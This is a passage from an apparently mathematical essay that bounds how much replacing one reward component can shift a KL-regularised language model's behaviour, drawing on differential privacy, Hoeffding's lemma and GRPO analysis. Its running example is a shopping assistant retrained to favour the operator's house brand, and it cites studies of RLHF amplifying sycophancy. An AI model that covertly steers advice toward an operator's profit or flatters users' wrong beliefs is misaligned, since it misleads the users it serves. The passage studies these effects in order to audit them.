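Their result improves on Atar and Zeitouni's earlier bound, which is $\mathcal{H}/\ln 3$ in the convention used here. That bound reaches 100 points when $\mathcal{H}$ is about 1.1, so for a substitution it no longer limits the change once $s$ exceeds 0.55.

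Someone who knows both sets of scores can use the actual Hilbert distance in place of $2s$. For the headphones, $\tanh(2.6/4)$ gives 57.2 points, just above the true 55.5. It also helps to know the starting probability $p$ of the behaviour in question. Cohen and Fausti derive a limit for this case as well, and for a substitution it becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)(e^{2s}-1)}{1+p(e^{2s}-1)}$$

This is the odds formula from the previous section with the original $p$ subtracted. A behaviour with an intended probability of 1% can gain at most 34.5 points when $s = 2$, less than half of what the total-variation limit allows. Knowing the entire intended policy is much less useful if the auditor doesn't know which behaviour matters. Cohen and Fausti note that when there are many outcomes, some set of them is likely to have a probability close to the value at which the shift can be largest. This will usually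 be true for a language model because it has so many possible responses.

### The average log-ratio

The KL divergence includes every response, weighted by how often it occurs, whereas total variation depends on a single set of responses. For the headphones, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{int}})$ is 0.775 nats, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{int}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sub}})$, which averages over the intended policy's responses, is 0.668 nats.

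To find the limit, write $X = w\delta/\beta$ for the change in a response's exponent. The formula for the ratio of the two policies gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{int}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{sub}}) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}\big[e^{X}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[X]$$

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits the right-hand side. If a random variable always lies in an interval of length $c$, then

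$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^X\big] - \mathbb{E}[X] \le \frac{c^2}{8}$$

For a substitution, $X$ lies between $-s$ and $s$, so $c = 2s$ and the KL divergence is at most $s^2/2$. For an added or deleted component, $c = s$ and the bound is $s^2/8$. Swapping the two policies only changes the sign of $X$, so the same bounds hold for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{int}})$.

The lemma has a short proof, which consists of switching the substitution on gradually. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{int}}\, e^{\lambda X}$, so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the intended policy and $\lambda = 1$ the substituted one, and let $K(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[e^{\lambda X}]$. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives the derivatives of such a function:

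$$K'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[X], \qquad K''(\lambda) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}[X]$$

A variable between $-s$ and $s$ has variance at most $s^2$, with equality when half the probability lies at each end, so the second derivative of $K$ never exceeds $s^2$. Since $K$ starts at zero with slope $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[X]$, integrating twice gives $K(1) \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[X] + s^2/2$.

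*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same bound in another form. The KL divergence between two softmax policies is at most $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the largest change in any action's score and $\beta$ is the regularisation strength. Setting $\Delta = wR$ gives $s^2/2$. For an added component, subtracting $R/2$ from every score, as in the previous section, lowers the bound to $s^2/8$.

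These limits are slightly too large, because the variance cannot stay at its maximum. As $\lambda$ grows, probability collects at the upper end of the interval and $X$ varies less. If the log-ratios of two distributions lie in an interval of length $\eta$, the largest possible KL divergence is exactly

$$\frac{\eta}{e^\eta - 1} + \log\frac{e^\eta - 1}{\eta} - 1$$

with $\eta = 2s$ for a substitution and $\eta = s$ for an addition or deletion. Researchers in differential privacy study algorithms with this property under the name "bounded range". Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, use the expression to limit the average log-ratio of such algorithms, and apply Hoeffding's lemma to the fluctuations around that average. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, prove that it is also the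 best possible constant for concentrated differential privacy, a standard that limits a whole family of divergences, of which KL is one. The earlier constant, $\eta^2/8$, is exact only as $\eta$ approaches zero.

At $s = 2$, the exact limit is 1.67 nats, compared with 2 from Hoeffding's lemma. Harrison and Manurangsi construct a pair of distributions that reaches the exact limit, which here corresponds to a behaviour whose probability rises from 5.7% to 76.9%. In the headphone example, where the Hilbert distance is 2.6, the exact limit is 0.776 nats and the actual value is 0.775.

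Using only the fact that each log-ratio lies between $-2s$ and $2s$ gives too loose a limit. For log-ratios between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, Harrison and Manurangsi list the tight constant as $\varepsilon \tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. When $s = 2$, $\varepsilon$ is 4 and the constant is 3.86 nats. This is more than twice the correct limit because it allows one response to gain 4 nats while another loses 4, which a single substitution with $s = 2$ cannot cause.

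### Why most behaviours change much less

So far every limit assumes the least favourable scores. To estimate what a particular substitution does to a particular behaviour $S$, let $\mathbf{1}_S$ be 1 for responses in $S$ and 0 for all others. The probability of $S$ under the substituted policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[\mathbf{1}_S e^X] / \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[e^X]$. Subtracting its intended probability, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[\mathbf{1}_S]$, leaves a covariance:

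$$\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(S) - \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{int}}\big(\mathbf{1}_S,\, e^{X}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}\big[e^{X}\big]}$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this formula for the change from a starting model to the model trained from it. Here the intended policy takes the place of the starting model. (Their $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the one used here.)

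When $X$ is small, $e^X$ is close to $1 + X$, and the change is approximately

$$\frac{w}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{int}}(\delta, \mathbf{1}_S) = \frac{w}{\beta}\; p(1-p)\,\big(\bar\delta_S - \bar\delta_{\text{not }S}\big)$$

where $p$ is the intended probability of $S$, and the last bracket is the average of $\delta$ among responses that show the behaviour minus its average among those that do not.

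In the headphones example, if the third criterion had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, $s$ would be 0.2 and the intended policy would choose response B 34.6% of the time. The average of $\delta$ is 0.6 for B and −0.7 for the others, so the approximation predicts an increase of $0.2 \times 0.346 \times 0.654 \times 1.3$, or 5.9 points. The true increase is 6.1, and the total-variation limit is 10.0. At the original weight of 0.1, the approximation is poor, predicting 33.6 points when the actual change is 55.5.

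The formula gives several reasons why a typical shift is small. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for behaviours that the intended policy almost never or almost always shows. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model has little room to become more sycophantic if it already gives one answer with high probability whatever the user believes. The difference in average $\delta$ is also small for most behaviours. Rewarding advice that favours the operator's products, instead of impartial advice, strongly affects which brand the assistant recommends but probably has very little effect on whether the reply uses bullet points. If $\delta$ is statistically independent of a behaviour under the intended policy, the exact formula gives a change of zero, however large $s$ is.

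Scores also tend to vary less than their range allows. Suppose that, among the intended policy's responses to a prompt, the declared and replacement criteria each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation of $\delta$ is then also 0.1. The covariance of $\delta$ with any behaviour is at most this standard deviation times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ never exceeds 0.5, the covariance is at most 0.05. With $w/\beta = 2$, the largest shift is about 10 points, although $s$ is still 2 and the worst-case limit is still 76.2 points. The KL divergence, which for small shifts is about half the variance of $X$, is 0.02 nats instead of a possible 1.67.

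An average can also be misleading because the exact formula contains $e^X$, so a few responses with a very high $\delta$ can outweigh many with a slightly negative one. Shapira and colleagues warn that such responses can reverse the direction of a change as optimisation becomes stronger. For example, suppose $\delta$ is −0.1 for 99% of the responses that show some behaviour, 1 for the other 1%, and 0 for all responses without the behaviour. The average of $\delta$ is lower with the behaviour than without, so the approximation predicts a decrease. At $w/\beta = 2$ the odds of the behaviour do fall, by a factor of 0.88, but at 5 they double, and at 10 they grow about 220-fold. A covariance measured on ordinary samples might not reveal this at all, because only 1% of the responses with the behaviour cause the increase.

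Shapira and colleagues tested how well average scores predict the direction of a change. They sampled 128 answers to each of a set of factual questions in which the user expresses a wrong belief, instructing the model to agree with the user in half of the answers and to correct the user in the other half. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then generated new answers without these instructions and kept the highest-scoring of $N$. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports using average scores to predict the direction of a shift, but it does not test the predicted size, because choosing the best of $N$ answers is a different procedure from KL-regularised training.

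### What a substitution costs in declared reward

The KL divergence between the two policies has a practical meaning. The first section showed that $J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. At the optimum the divergence is zero, which leaves $J(\pi^*) = \beta \log Z$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

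*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states this identity for each prompt as a standard fact, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves it for the average over prompts.

Now let $J$ be the objective with the declared criteria, so that $\pi^*$ is the intended policy, and let $\pi$ be the substituted one. By the declared standard, the substitution costs $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{int}})$, which is at most

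$$\frac{\beta s^2}{2} = \frac{w^2R^2}{2\beta}$$

For the headphones, the declared objective falls by $0.05 \times 0.775$, or 0.039. A drop in average reward from 1.330 to 1.297 accounts for 0.033 of this, and an increase in the KL penalty accounts for the other 0.006. The total fall is only about 3%, even though the assistant now recommends the house brand in 71% of its replies instead of 15%.

A policy can therefore be nearly optimal by the declared standard and still behave very differently from the optimal one. Foster and colleagues judge a trained policy by its regret, the left-hand side of the identity, and ask for it to be below some small number $\varepsilon$. By the identity, this is equivalent to a KL divergence below $\varepsilon/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a regret of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.2 nats. A small regret is good evidence of similar behaviour only if it is small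 compared with $\beta$.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends the identity to tasks with many steps. The loss is then $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the policy $\pi$ itself reaches. For a language model each token is a step, so the total divergence over all the tokens of a response is on average at most $s^2/2$. With $s = 2$ and 500 tokens, the average divergence is at most 0.004 nats per token.

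When $s$ is small, the cost is about $w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta)$, so it depends on how much the scores typically differ, not on the largest possible difference. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar bound without the approximation. If the error in the estimated scores differs by at most $\beta$ between any two actions, the resulting loss at a step is at most $3/(4\beta)$ times the variance of the error. A substitution is certain to meet this condition only if $2wR \le \beta$, which means $s \le 0.5$. Using variances instead of worst-case errors reduced the paper's bound on the total loss by a factor equal to the planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead the rewards matter).

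### Where each limit stops being useful

The table gives the limits for a substitution. With a weight of 0.1 and a range of 1, its rows correspond to KL coefficients of 1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001. For an added or deleted component, the limits are in the row for half its $s$.

| $s$ | Largest factor for the odds, $e^{2s}$ | Highest new value of a 1% behaviour | Total variation, $\tanh(s/2)$ | KL divergence, $s^2/2$ | KL divergence, exact limit |
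|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 1.22% | 5.0 points | 0.005 nats | 0.005 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.67% | 24.5 points | 0.125 nats | 0.123 nats |
| 2 | 54.6 | 35.5% | 76.2 points | 2 nats | 1.67 nats |
| 100 | $7 \times 10^{86}$ | practically 100% | practically 100 points | 5,000 nats | 193.7 nats |

Total variation is a poor guide to rare behaviours, even in the first row. Its limit of 5 points would allow a 1% behaviour to reach 6%, while the odds formula caps it at 1.22%. For common behaviours, the limit passes 90 points at an $s$ of about 2.9 and 99 points at about 5.3, after which it rules out almost nothing.

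The rarer the behaviour, the larger $s$ can be before the odds formula stops being useful. The formula allows a 1% behaviour to exceed 99% once $s$ is about 4.6, and a one-in-a-million behaviour to do so at about 9.2. At $s = 100$ it is useful only for events far rarer than any behaviour that anyone would want to check, such as the appearance of an exact, long string of words. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole string has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$, and no substitution could raise that above $2 \times 10^{-64}$.

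The simple KL limit, $s^2/2$, is looser than $2s$ when $s > 4$. The $2s$ limit holds because KL is an average of log-ratios, none of which can exceed $2s$. KL limits also bound changes in probability only indirectly. The usual conversion, Pinsker's inequality, bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Applied to $s^2/2$, it gives $s/2$, which is close to $\tanh(s/2)$ for small $s$ but already reaches 100 points at $s = 2$.

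The exact KL limit still restricts how much declared reward can be lost. In the last row, where $\beta$ is 0.001, Hoeffding's lemma gives a maximum loss of 5, but the exact limit gives only 0.194. A component with a weight of 0.1 cannot cause a loss much larger than that, because replacing it changes no response's total reward by more than 0.1. However, the same component could raise the probability of a behaviour from 1% to almost 100%.

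## Where else has this bound been proved, and what do those proofs add?

Data privacy researchers proved the $2s$ limit years before anyone applied it to language models. They wanted to know how far one person's record can change the result of an analysis, and the same mathematics describes how far one reward component can shift a policy. Their work also covers long records of responses and scores that occasionally fall outside their range.

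### From a person's record to a reward component

Suppose a shop wants to announce its most popular headphones without revealing what any one customer bought. If it always names the top seller, a single purchase could decide a close race. It can instead pick the answer at random, with better odds for products that sold more. Differential privacy limits how much such a choice may depend on one customer. A random procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

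$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced a general method, now called the exponential mechanism. It gives each option $a$ a utility $u(a; D)$, here the number of sales, and picks $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\, u(a; D)}{2\Delta}\Big)$$

The sensitivity $\Delta$ is the most that changing one record can change any option's utility. For sales counts it is 1. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a model that sold 100 pairs is chosen over one that sold 98 with odds of $e$ to 1, a probability of 73%. If one buyer had chosen the other model instead, both would have sold 99 and the odds would be even, so that one choice changes the odds by a factor of $e$, which is exactly the limit.

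The KL-regularised optimum has the same form, apart from the reference policy:

| Choosing an option privately | Replacing a criterion |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The set of criteria |
| One person's record | What one component scores |
| Option | Response |
| Utility | Total reward |
| Sensitivity $\Delta$ | $wR$ |
| $\varepsilon/(2\Delta)$ | $1/\beta$ |
| $\varepsilon$ | $2wR/\beta = 2s$ |

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version as their Lemma 1, the source of the $2\Delta/\beta$ bound in the second section. The lemma guarantees differential privacy for any reference policy, with $\varepsilon = 2s$ for a substitution. Their proof bounds two factors separately. A response's own exponential can grow by a factor of at most $e^s$, and the normaliser can shrink by a factor of at most $e^s$. For the house-brand headphones these factors are 3.32 and 1.40, and each could have been as large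 as 7.39.

The bound holds for any reference policy, and a similar result in Bayesian statistics holds for any prior. *Privacy for Free* (2015) shows that releasing one random draw from a Bayesian posterior distribution is $4B$-differentially private, whatever the prior, if every record's log-likelihood lies between $-B$ and $B$. The prior corresponds to the reference policy, and a record's log-likelihood corresponds to a component's score times $w/\beta$. The log-likelihood has a range of $2B$, so $s = 2B$ and the guarantee is again $2s$. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) assumes only that swapping one record changes the log-likelihood by at most $C$, and proves a guarantee of $2C$, which is also $2s$ because $C = s$ here.

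McSherry and Talwar were interested in honesty as well as privacy. People who report information to a mechanism have little reason to lie if they can barely affect the outcome. Whoever writes the third criterion for the shopping assistant is in a similar position. No response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{2s}$, so the same limit applies to the average of any non-negative quantity that depends on the response, such as the operator's profit per reply. With $\beta = 2$, $s$ would be 0.05 and a substitution could raise that profit by at most 10.5%. At $\beta = 0.05$ the limit is a factor of 54.6, which would do little to discourage a substitution.

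Privacy guarantees are usually stronger than this because one record is a small part of a large dataset. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues study, an action's estimated reward is an average over $N$ records with rewards between 0 and $R$. Adding or removing a record changes that average by at most $2R/(N-1)$, so the guarantee improves with more data. Collecting more data does not change a component's $wR$.

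Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, protect the preference labels that raters provide. Their $\varepsilon$ measures how much the learner can find out about a label. It does not limit the effect of a new criterion, so their privacy theorems do not give this bound.

### Bounded range

Differential privacy alone allows a larger change than a substitution can cause. At $s = 2$, it would let the odds between two responses change by a factor of almost 3,000, while a substitution can change them by a factor of at most 54.6.

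Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, defined a property that closes this gap. They worked at LinkedIn and wanted to report lists such as the most popular articles without exposing individual users. A procedure has $\varepsilon$-bounded range if, for datasets that differ in one record and any two results $y_1$ and $y_2$,

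$$\frac{\Pr[M(D)=y_1]}{\Pr[M(D')=y_1]} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \frac{\Pr[M(D)=y_2]}{\Pr[M(D')=y_2]}$$

With $\varepsilon = 2s$, this is the second section's limit on the odds between two responses, which is also a limit on Hilbert's metric. Equivalently, all the log-ratios between the two policies lie in some interval of length $2s$.

Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a short proof that this interval must contain zero. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all rise or all fall. Bounded range with parameter $\varepsilon$ therefore implies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, but $\varepsilon$-differential privacy only implies bounded range with parameter $2\varepsilon$. In the headphone example the log-ratios run from −1.06 to 1.54, an interval of length 2.6. If $s = 2$ and one response's log-probability rises by 3 nats,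 no other response's log-probability can fall by more than 1.

The difference matters most for behaviours of moderate probability. The table compares the two limits at $s = 2$. The middle column shows the stricter of the results from applying the privacy guarantee to the behaviour and to its absence.

| Intended probability | Highest under differential privacy alone | Highest under bounded range |
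|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.6% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 99.1% | 98.2% |

Bounded range also avoids a flaw in sensitivity, which counts changes that raise every option's utility equally. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020) give an example in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*. The dataset is a single bit $x$, the options are $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the utility is $x + y$, so the sensitivity is 1. Adding $10x$ to the utility raises the sensitivity to 11 but leaves the mechanism's probabilities unchanged, because $x$ raises both options equally and the choice reveals nothing about $x$ in either case.

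They replace sensitivity with the range of the change, which is the largest change in any option's utility minus the smallest. In the example, the range is zero. It is never more than twice the sensitivity, and it equals the sensitivity when a change can only move utilities in one direction. The earlier results for components follow without separate rules, because the range is at most $2wR$ for a replaced criterion and $wR$ for an added one. Jinshuo Dong (2020) advises users of exponential mechanisms to use range instead of sensitivity.

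The advice is especially useful when scores are large but vary little. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) considers a loss that can change by at most $G$ per unit of distance between two outputs. If no two outputs are further apart than $d$, the loss varies by at most $Gd$. The privacy guarantee then depends on $Gd$ and holds without a limit on the loss itself.

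Rogers and Steinke also point out that the exponential mechanism is equivalent to adding noise to each option's score and choosing the option with the highest noisy score. The noise must come from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. For a KL-regularised policy, the noise has scale $\beta$, and each response's score before noise is its total reward plus $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. So $s$ measures a component's range relative to the noise scale. Noise from the Laplace or exponential distribution also gives a private choice, but without the same improved guarantee.

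### When a few responses leave the range

A judge model told to score from 0 to 1 might write "10/10" for an odd reply, and the training software might read this as 10. The component's range is then strictly 10, and $s$ is 20 instead of 2. That value seems too pessimistic if such replies almost never occur.

The second part of Lemma 1 deals with this case. Suppose that the usual limit on score changes holds except on some set of responses, and that this set has total probability at most $q$ under both policies. For every behaviour $S$,

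$$\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(S) \le e^{2s}\, \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(S) + q\, e^{2s}$$

This is called approximate differential privacy. If $q$ is 0.1% and $s = 2$ for all other responses, a behaviour with an intended probability of 1% stays below $54.6\% + 5.5\%$, or about 60%.

The odds formula gives a much better result. Leave out the exceptional responses, apply the formula to the rest, and then assume that every exceptional response shows the behaviour. If $F(p)$ is the highest substituted probability from the second section, then

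$$\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}(S) \le (1-q)\, F\Big(\frac{p}{1-q}\Big) + q$$

For the 1% behaviour, the limit is 35.6%, barely above the 35.5% that applies without exceptions. For rare behaviours, most of the limit comes from the exceptions. They raise the limit for a one-in-a-million behaviour from 55 in a million to about 1,055 in a million, almost all of it from $q$.

The exceptional responses can dominate the substituted policy even if they are rare under the intended policy. Suppose one reply has an intended probability of one in a million and a declared score of 0, and the replacement scores it 10. With $w/\beta = 2$, its factor is $e^{20}$, or 485 million, while no other response's factor exceeds 7.4. The substituted policy would give this reply at least 98.5% of the time, so a parsing error that looks negligible before training can determine the result.

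Zhang and colleagues use the lemma for actions that appear only a few times in the data. One record can greatly change the average reward of such an action, so the usual limit fails for it. Their training objective penalises rarely tried actions, which keeps the probability of choosing them low.

### A record of many responses

So far, the bound has applied to a single response. The probability of a record of $T$ independent responses to fixed prompts is the product of the individual probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum of $T$ terms. Each term can be as large as $2s$, so the record's likelihood ratio can approach $e^{2sT}$.

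Suppose that ten customers ask for headphones and all ten get the house brand. The probability of this is about 7 in a billion under the intended policy and about 3% under the substituted policy, a ratio of nearly 5 million. But the expected number of house-brand recommendations rises only from 1.5 to 7.1, a factor of 4.65, which is the same factor as for a single response.

The expected count of a behaviour is the sum of its probabilities over the prompts, so if each probability grows by a factor of at most $e^{2s}$, the expected count does too, whatever $T$ is. The single-response limit is therefore enough to bound the expected number of customers who get biased advice, but bounding how easily someone could tell the two policies apart from a long record requires the limit for the whole record.

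However, the bound applies only when both policies get the same prompts. In a conversation they may not, because the assistant's first reply affects what the customer asks next. Suppose that under the intended policy, the assistant mentions the house brand in one first reply out of 1,000, then pushes an extended warranty in the second reply in one out of 1,000 of those conversations. The probability of both is one in a million. If training scores each reply separately, a substitution with $s = 2$ could raise each probability to 5.2%. The probability of both would then be about 2,700 in a million, which is far more than the 54.6-fold increase the bound allows.

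The limit of $2sT$ for a record is also usually very pessimistic, because a typical record contains some responses that became more likely and others that became less likely. Privacy researchers call the study of such totals composition. The table shows several limits for 100 responses with $s = 0.1$. The first always holds, and each of the others fails with a probability of at most 1%.

| What the limit uses | Largest log-ratio of the record |
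|---|---|
| The worst case for every response | 20 nats |
| Differential privacy | 8.1 nats |
| Bounded range, with the formula of Durfee and Rogers | 5.0 nats |
| Bounded range, with the average of Rogers and Steinke | 3.5 nats |

In the last row, the KL bound from the previous section limits the average log-ratio to 0.005 nats per response, or 0.5 in total. Random variation accounts for the other 3 nats. Rogers and Steinke stress that the average term is a quarter of what the standard privacy analysis gives ($\varepsilon^2/8$ instead of $\varepsilon^2/2$). This term matters more when $s$ is larger or the record is longer. It grows with the square of $s$ and in proportion to the number of responses, while the variation grows only in proportion to $s$ and to the square root of the number of responses.

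Dong and colleagues calculate the best possible limit for exponential mechanisms. For the same total loss of privacy, it allows about four times as many queries as the best limit for differentially private procedures in general. They also find that the best limit is looser when an analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier results than when all the queries are fixed in advance. This was unexpected, because the distinction makes no difference for differential privacy in general. For a language model, the two cases correspond to a questioner who adapts each prompt to the replies so far and to a fixed list of prompts. The 3.5 nats in the table cover both.

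Zhang and colleagues mention that other researchers add noise during training to make the trained policy itself private. That protection does not weaken, however many responses anyone draws. A KL penalty protects only the individual draws. This is a drawback for privacy, but it also means that someone with both policies can detect a substitution by drawing enough samples from each.

### Errors in estimated values

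Mai and Jaillet reached their bound, which the second section mentioned, while studying an agent that does not know exactly how its actions change the world. The agent plans for the worst plausible case and has to approximate its calculations. If its value estimates are off by at most $\epsilon$, and the worst-case calculation by at most $\xi$, then no action's probability is wrong by more than

$$e^{2(\epsilon + \xi)/\beta} - 1$$

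Here $\beta$ is the strength of an entropy bonus. Setting $\epsilon + \xi = wR$ turns this into $e^{2s} - 1$. The proof also works for multi-step decisions, where an action's value includes everything that may follow.

It is loose, though, as a limit on the change in probability. At $s = 0.1$ it gives 22 percentage points, compared with 5 from the total-variation bound, and above $s = 0.35$ it exceeds 100 points. Mai and Jaillet wanted to know how precise a calculation must be to bring the policy close to the optimum. The errors are small in that setting, so a loose constant does little harm.

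### The regulariser as an imagined adversary

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the optimal policy for a regularised objective is also optimal, without regularisation, for a certain worst-case reward. This reward can be thought of as the choice of an adversary who tries to hurt the agent but is penalised for departing from the original reward. The regularised policy is a best response to this adversary.

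Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes the policy can withstand. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the total reward of response $y$, negative if the adversary raises it. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse), the permitted changes are those with

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,d(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

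For any such change, the average of the new reward under the same policy $\pi$ is at least $J(\pi)$, the value of the original objective including its penalty. The adversary can lower the reward for some responses only by raising it for others. A larger $\beta$ allows more severe changes.

For the headphones, $J$ is 1.314 under the intended policy. The adversary's most harmful permitted choice gives each of the three responses that same total reward. The intended policy is optimal for that reward, as Husain and colleagues prove, but so is every other policy, because all the responses have the same reward.

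The actual substitution, from impartial advice to "favours the operator's products", is not a permitted change. Its sum is 2.93, well above 1. The intended policy would earn 1.280 under the new criteria, which is less than 1.314.

Even a permitted change can lead to very different behaviour after retraining. Suppose the replacement keeps the declared scores for A and C but raises the house brand's score from 0.3 to 1. The sum is now 0.77, so the guarantee holds. This is trivial here, because a fixed policy cannot earn less when one reward rises and none falls. But a developer who trains on the new scores gets a policy that recommends the house brand 42% of the time instead of 15%. The adversary result protects only the reward that a fixed policy earns, while $2s$ limits how far a retrained policy can move.

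## Do the listed weight and range measure a component's real influence?

Every limit so far depends on $s = wR/\beta$, and an auditor would normally take $w$ and $R$ from a configuration file. Those values can misstate a component's real influence. A component may give scores outside its stated range, add to the reward many times in one task, or control whether other components give any reward. GRPO and related methods cause a larger problem because they rescale rewards before using them. Under GRPO, a component with a weight of 0.01 can almost completely determine which of two answers a policy gives.

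### What counts as the range

Components with equal weights can have unequal influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software tools, using one reward component for correct format and another for correct calls. Both had a weight of 1, but the format score was 0 or 1 and the correctness score ran from −3 to 3, so correctness would have six times the $s$ of format in the closed-form optimum.

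A stated range limits a component's influence only if the training software enforces it. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) includes a speed reward for programs that pass all their tests. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the program's running time to that of a reference solution, clipped to between 0 and 1. Without clipping, a correct program that took 50 times as long as the reference would score −49. At a weight of 0.2, that would subtract 9.8 from a total reward that is at most 1.5.

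The training software has to clip whatever number the component returns, so that the range holds for every possible replacement. If the clipping is a line inside the function that computes the speed score, anyone who replaces the function can leave that line out. Clipping in the training software would also have stopped the stray "10/10" in the previous section from counting as 10.

When a component scores each step of a task, or penalises each token, $R$ is the range of the total score. Suppose the shopping assistant takes up to ten steps, such as searching the catalogue and opening product pages, and the impartial-advice criterion scores each step from 0 to 1. If training adds these scores, $R$ is 10 and $s$ is 20 instead of 2. In general, if a task allows at most $T$ steps, each scored from 0 to 1, then $R = T$. Averaging the scores would keep $R$ at 1. Discounting, which multiplies each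 later score by another factor of $\gamma$, gives $R = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$, or about 6.5 for ten steps with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Early turns are the most exposed to a component that scores every turn. In the multi-turn version of GRPO that *SocialRL* (2026) analyses, the training signal for a turn is the discounted sum of the rescaled rewards from that turn to the end. In a ten-turn episode, the component therefore affects the first turn's signal through ten scores and the last turn's through one.

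### Components that switch others on or off

Developers sometimes pay one component only if another is high enough. Liu and colleagues, for example, tried rewarding short answers only when they were also correct. Whoever replaces the component that acts as the gate also gains control over the reward behind it. If component $k$ is the gate for component $l$, and scores start at zero, replacing $k$ can change a response's total reward by up to

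$$w_k R_k + w_l R_l$$

and this sum should take the place of $wR$ in $s$. Suppose helpfulness counted in the shopping assistant only when the impartial-advice score reached 0.5. The third criterion's $s$ would be $(0.1 + 1)/0.05 = 22$, although its listed weight would still be 0.1. Replacing helpfulness, the component behind the gate, would have no such extra effect.

Gates can also form chains. The coding reward of Hu and colleagues gives 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors, 0.60 for passing all tests and 0.20 for speed, and each of these requires the one before. If the software skips the later checks after a failure, the syntax check controls all five terms, which total 1.15, or 23 times its listed weight. If the chain holds only because a program with invalid syntax cannot run, replacing the syntax score would leave the other scores unchanged, and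 the check's influence would be its listed 0.05. The list of weights is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to read the code that combines the scores.

### GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and turns their total rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

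The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that it is the same as comparing each response with the average of the others, apart from a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective.

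*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves its advantages unchanged. Under GRPO, a component's weight therefore has no effect when it is the only component, and a small component's weight has no effect when all the other scores tie. Suppose the shopping assistant writes eight replies about headphones, all equally helpful and accurate, and the third criterion gives 1 to four of them and 0 to the rest. At a weight of 0.1, the totals differ by 0.1 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At a weight of 0.001, the difference and the standard deviation are both 100 times smaller, so the advantages are still +1 and −1.

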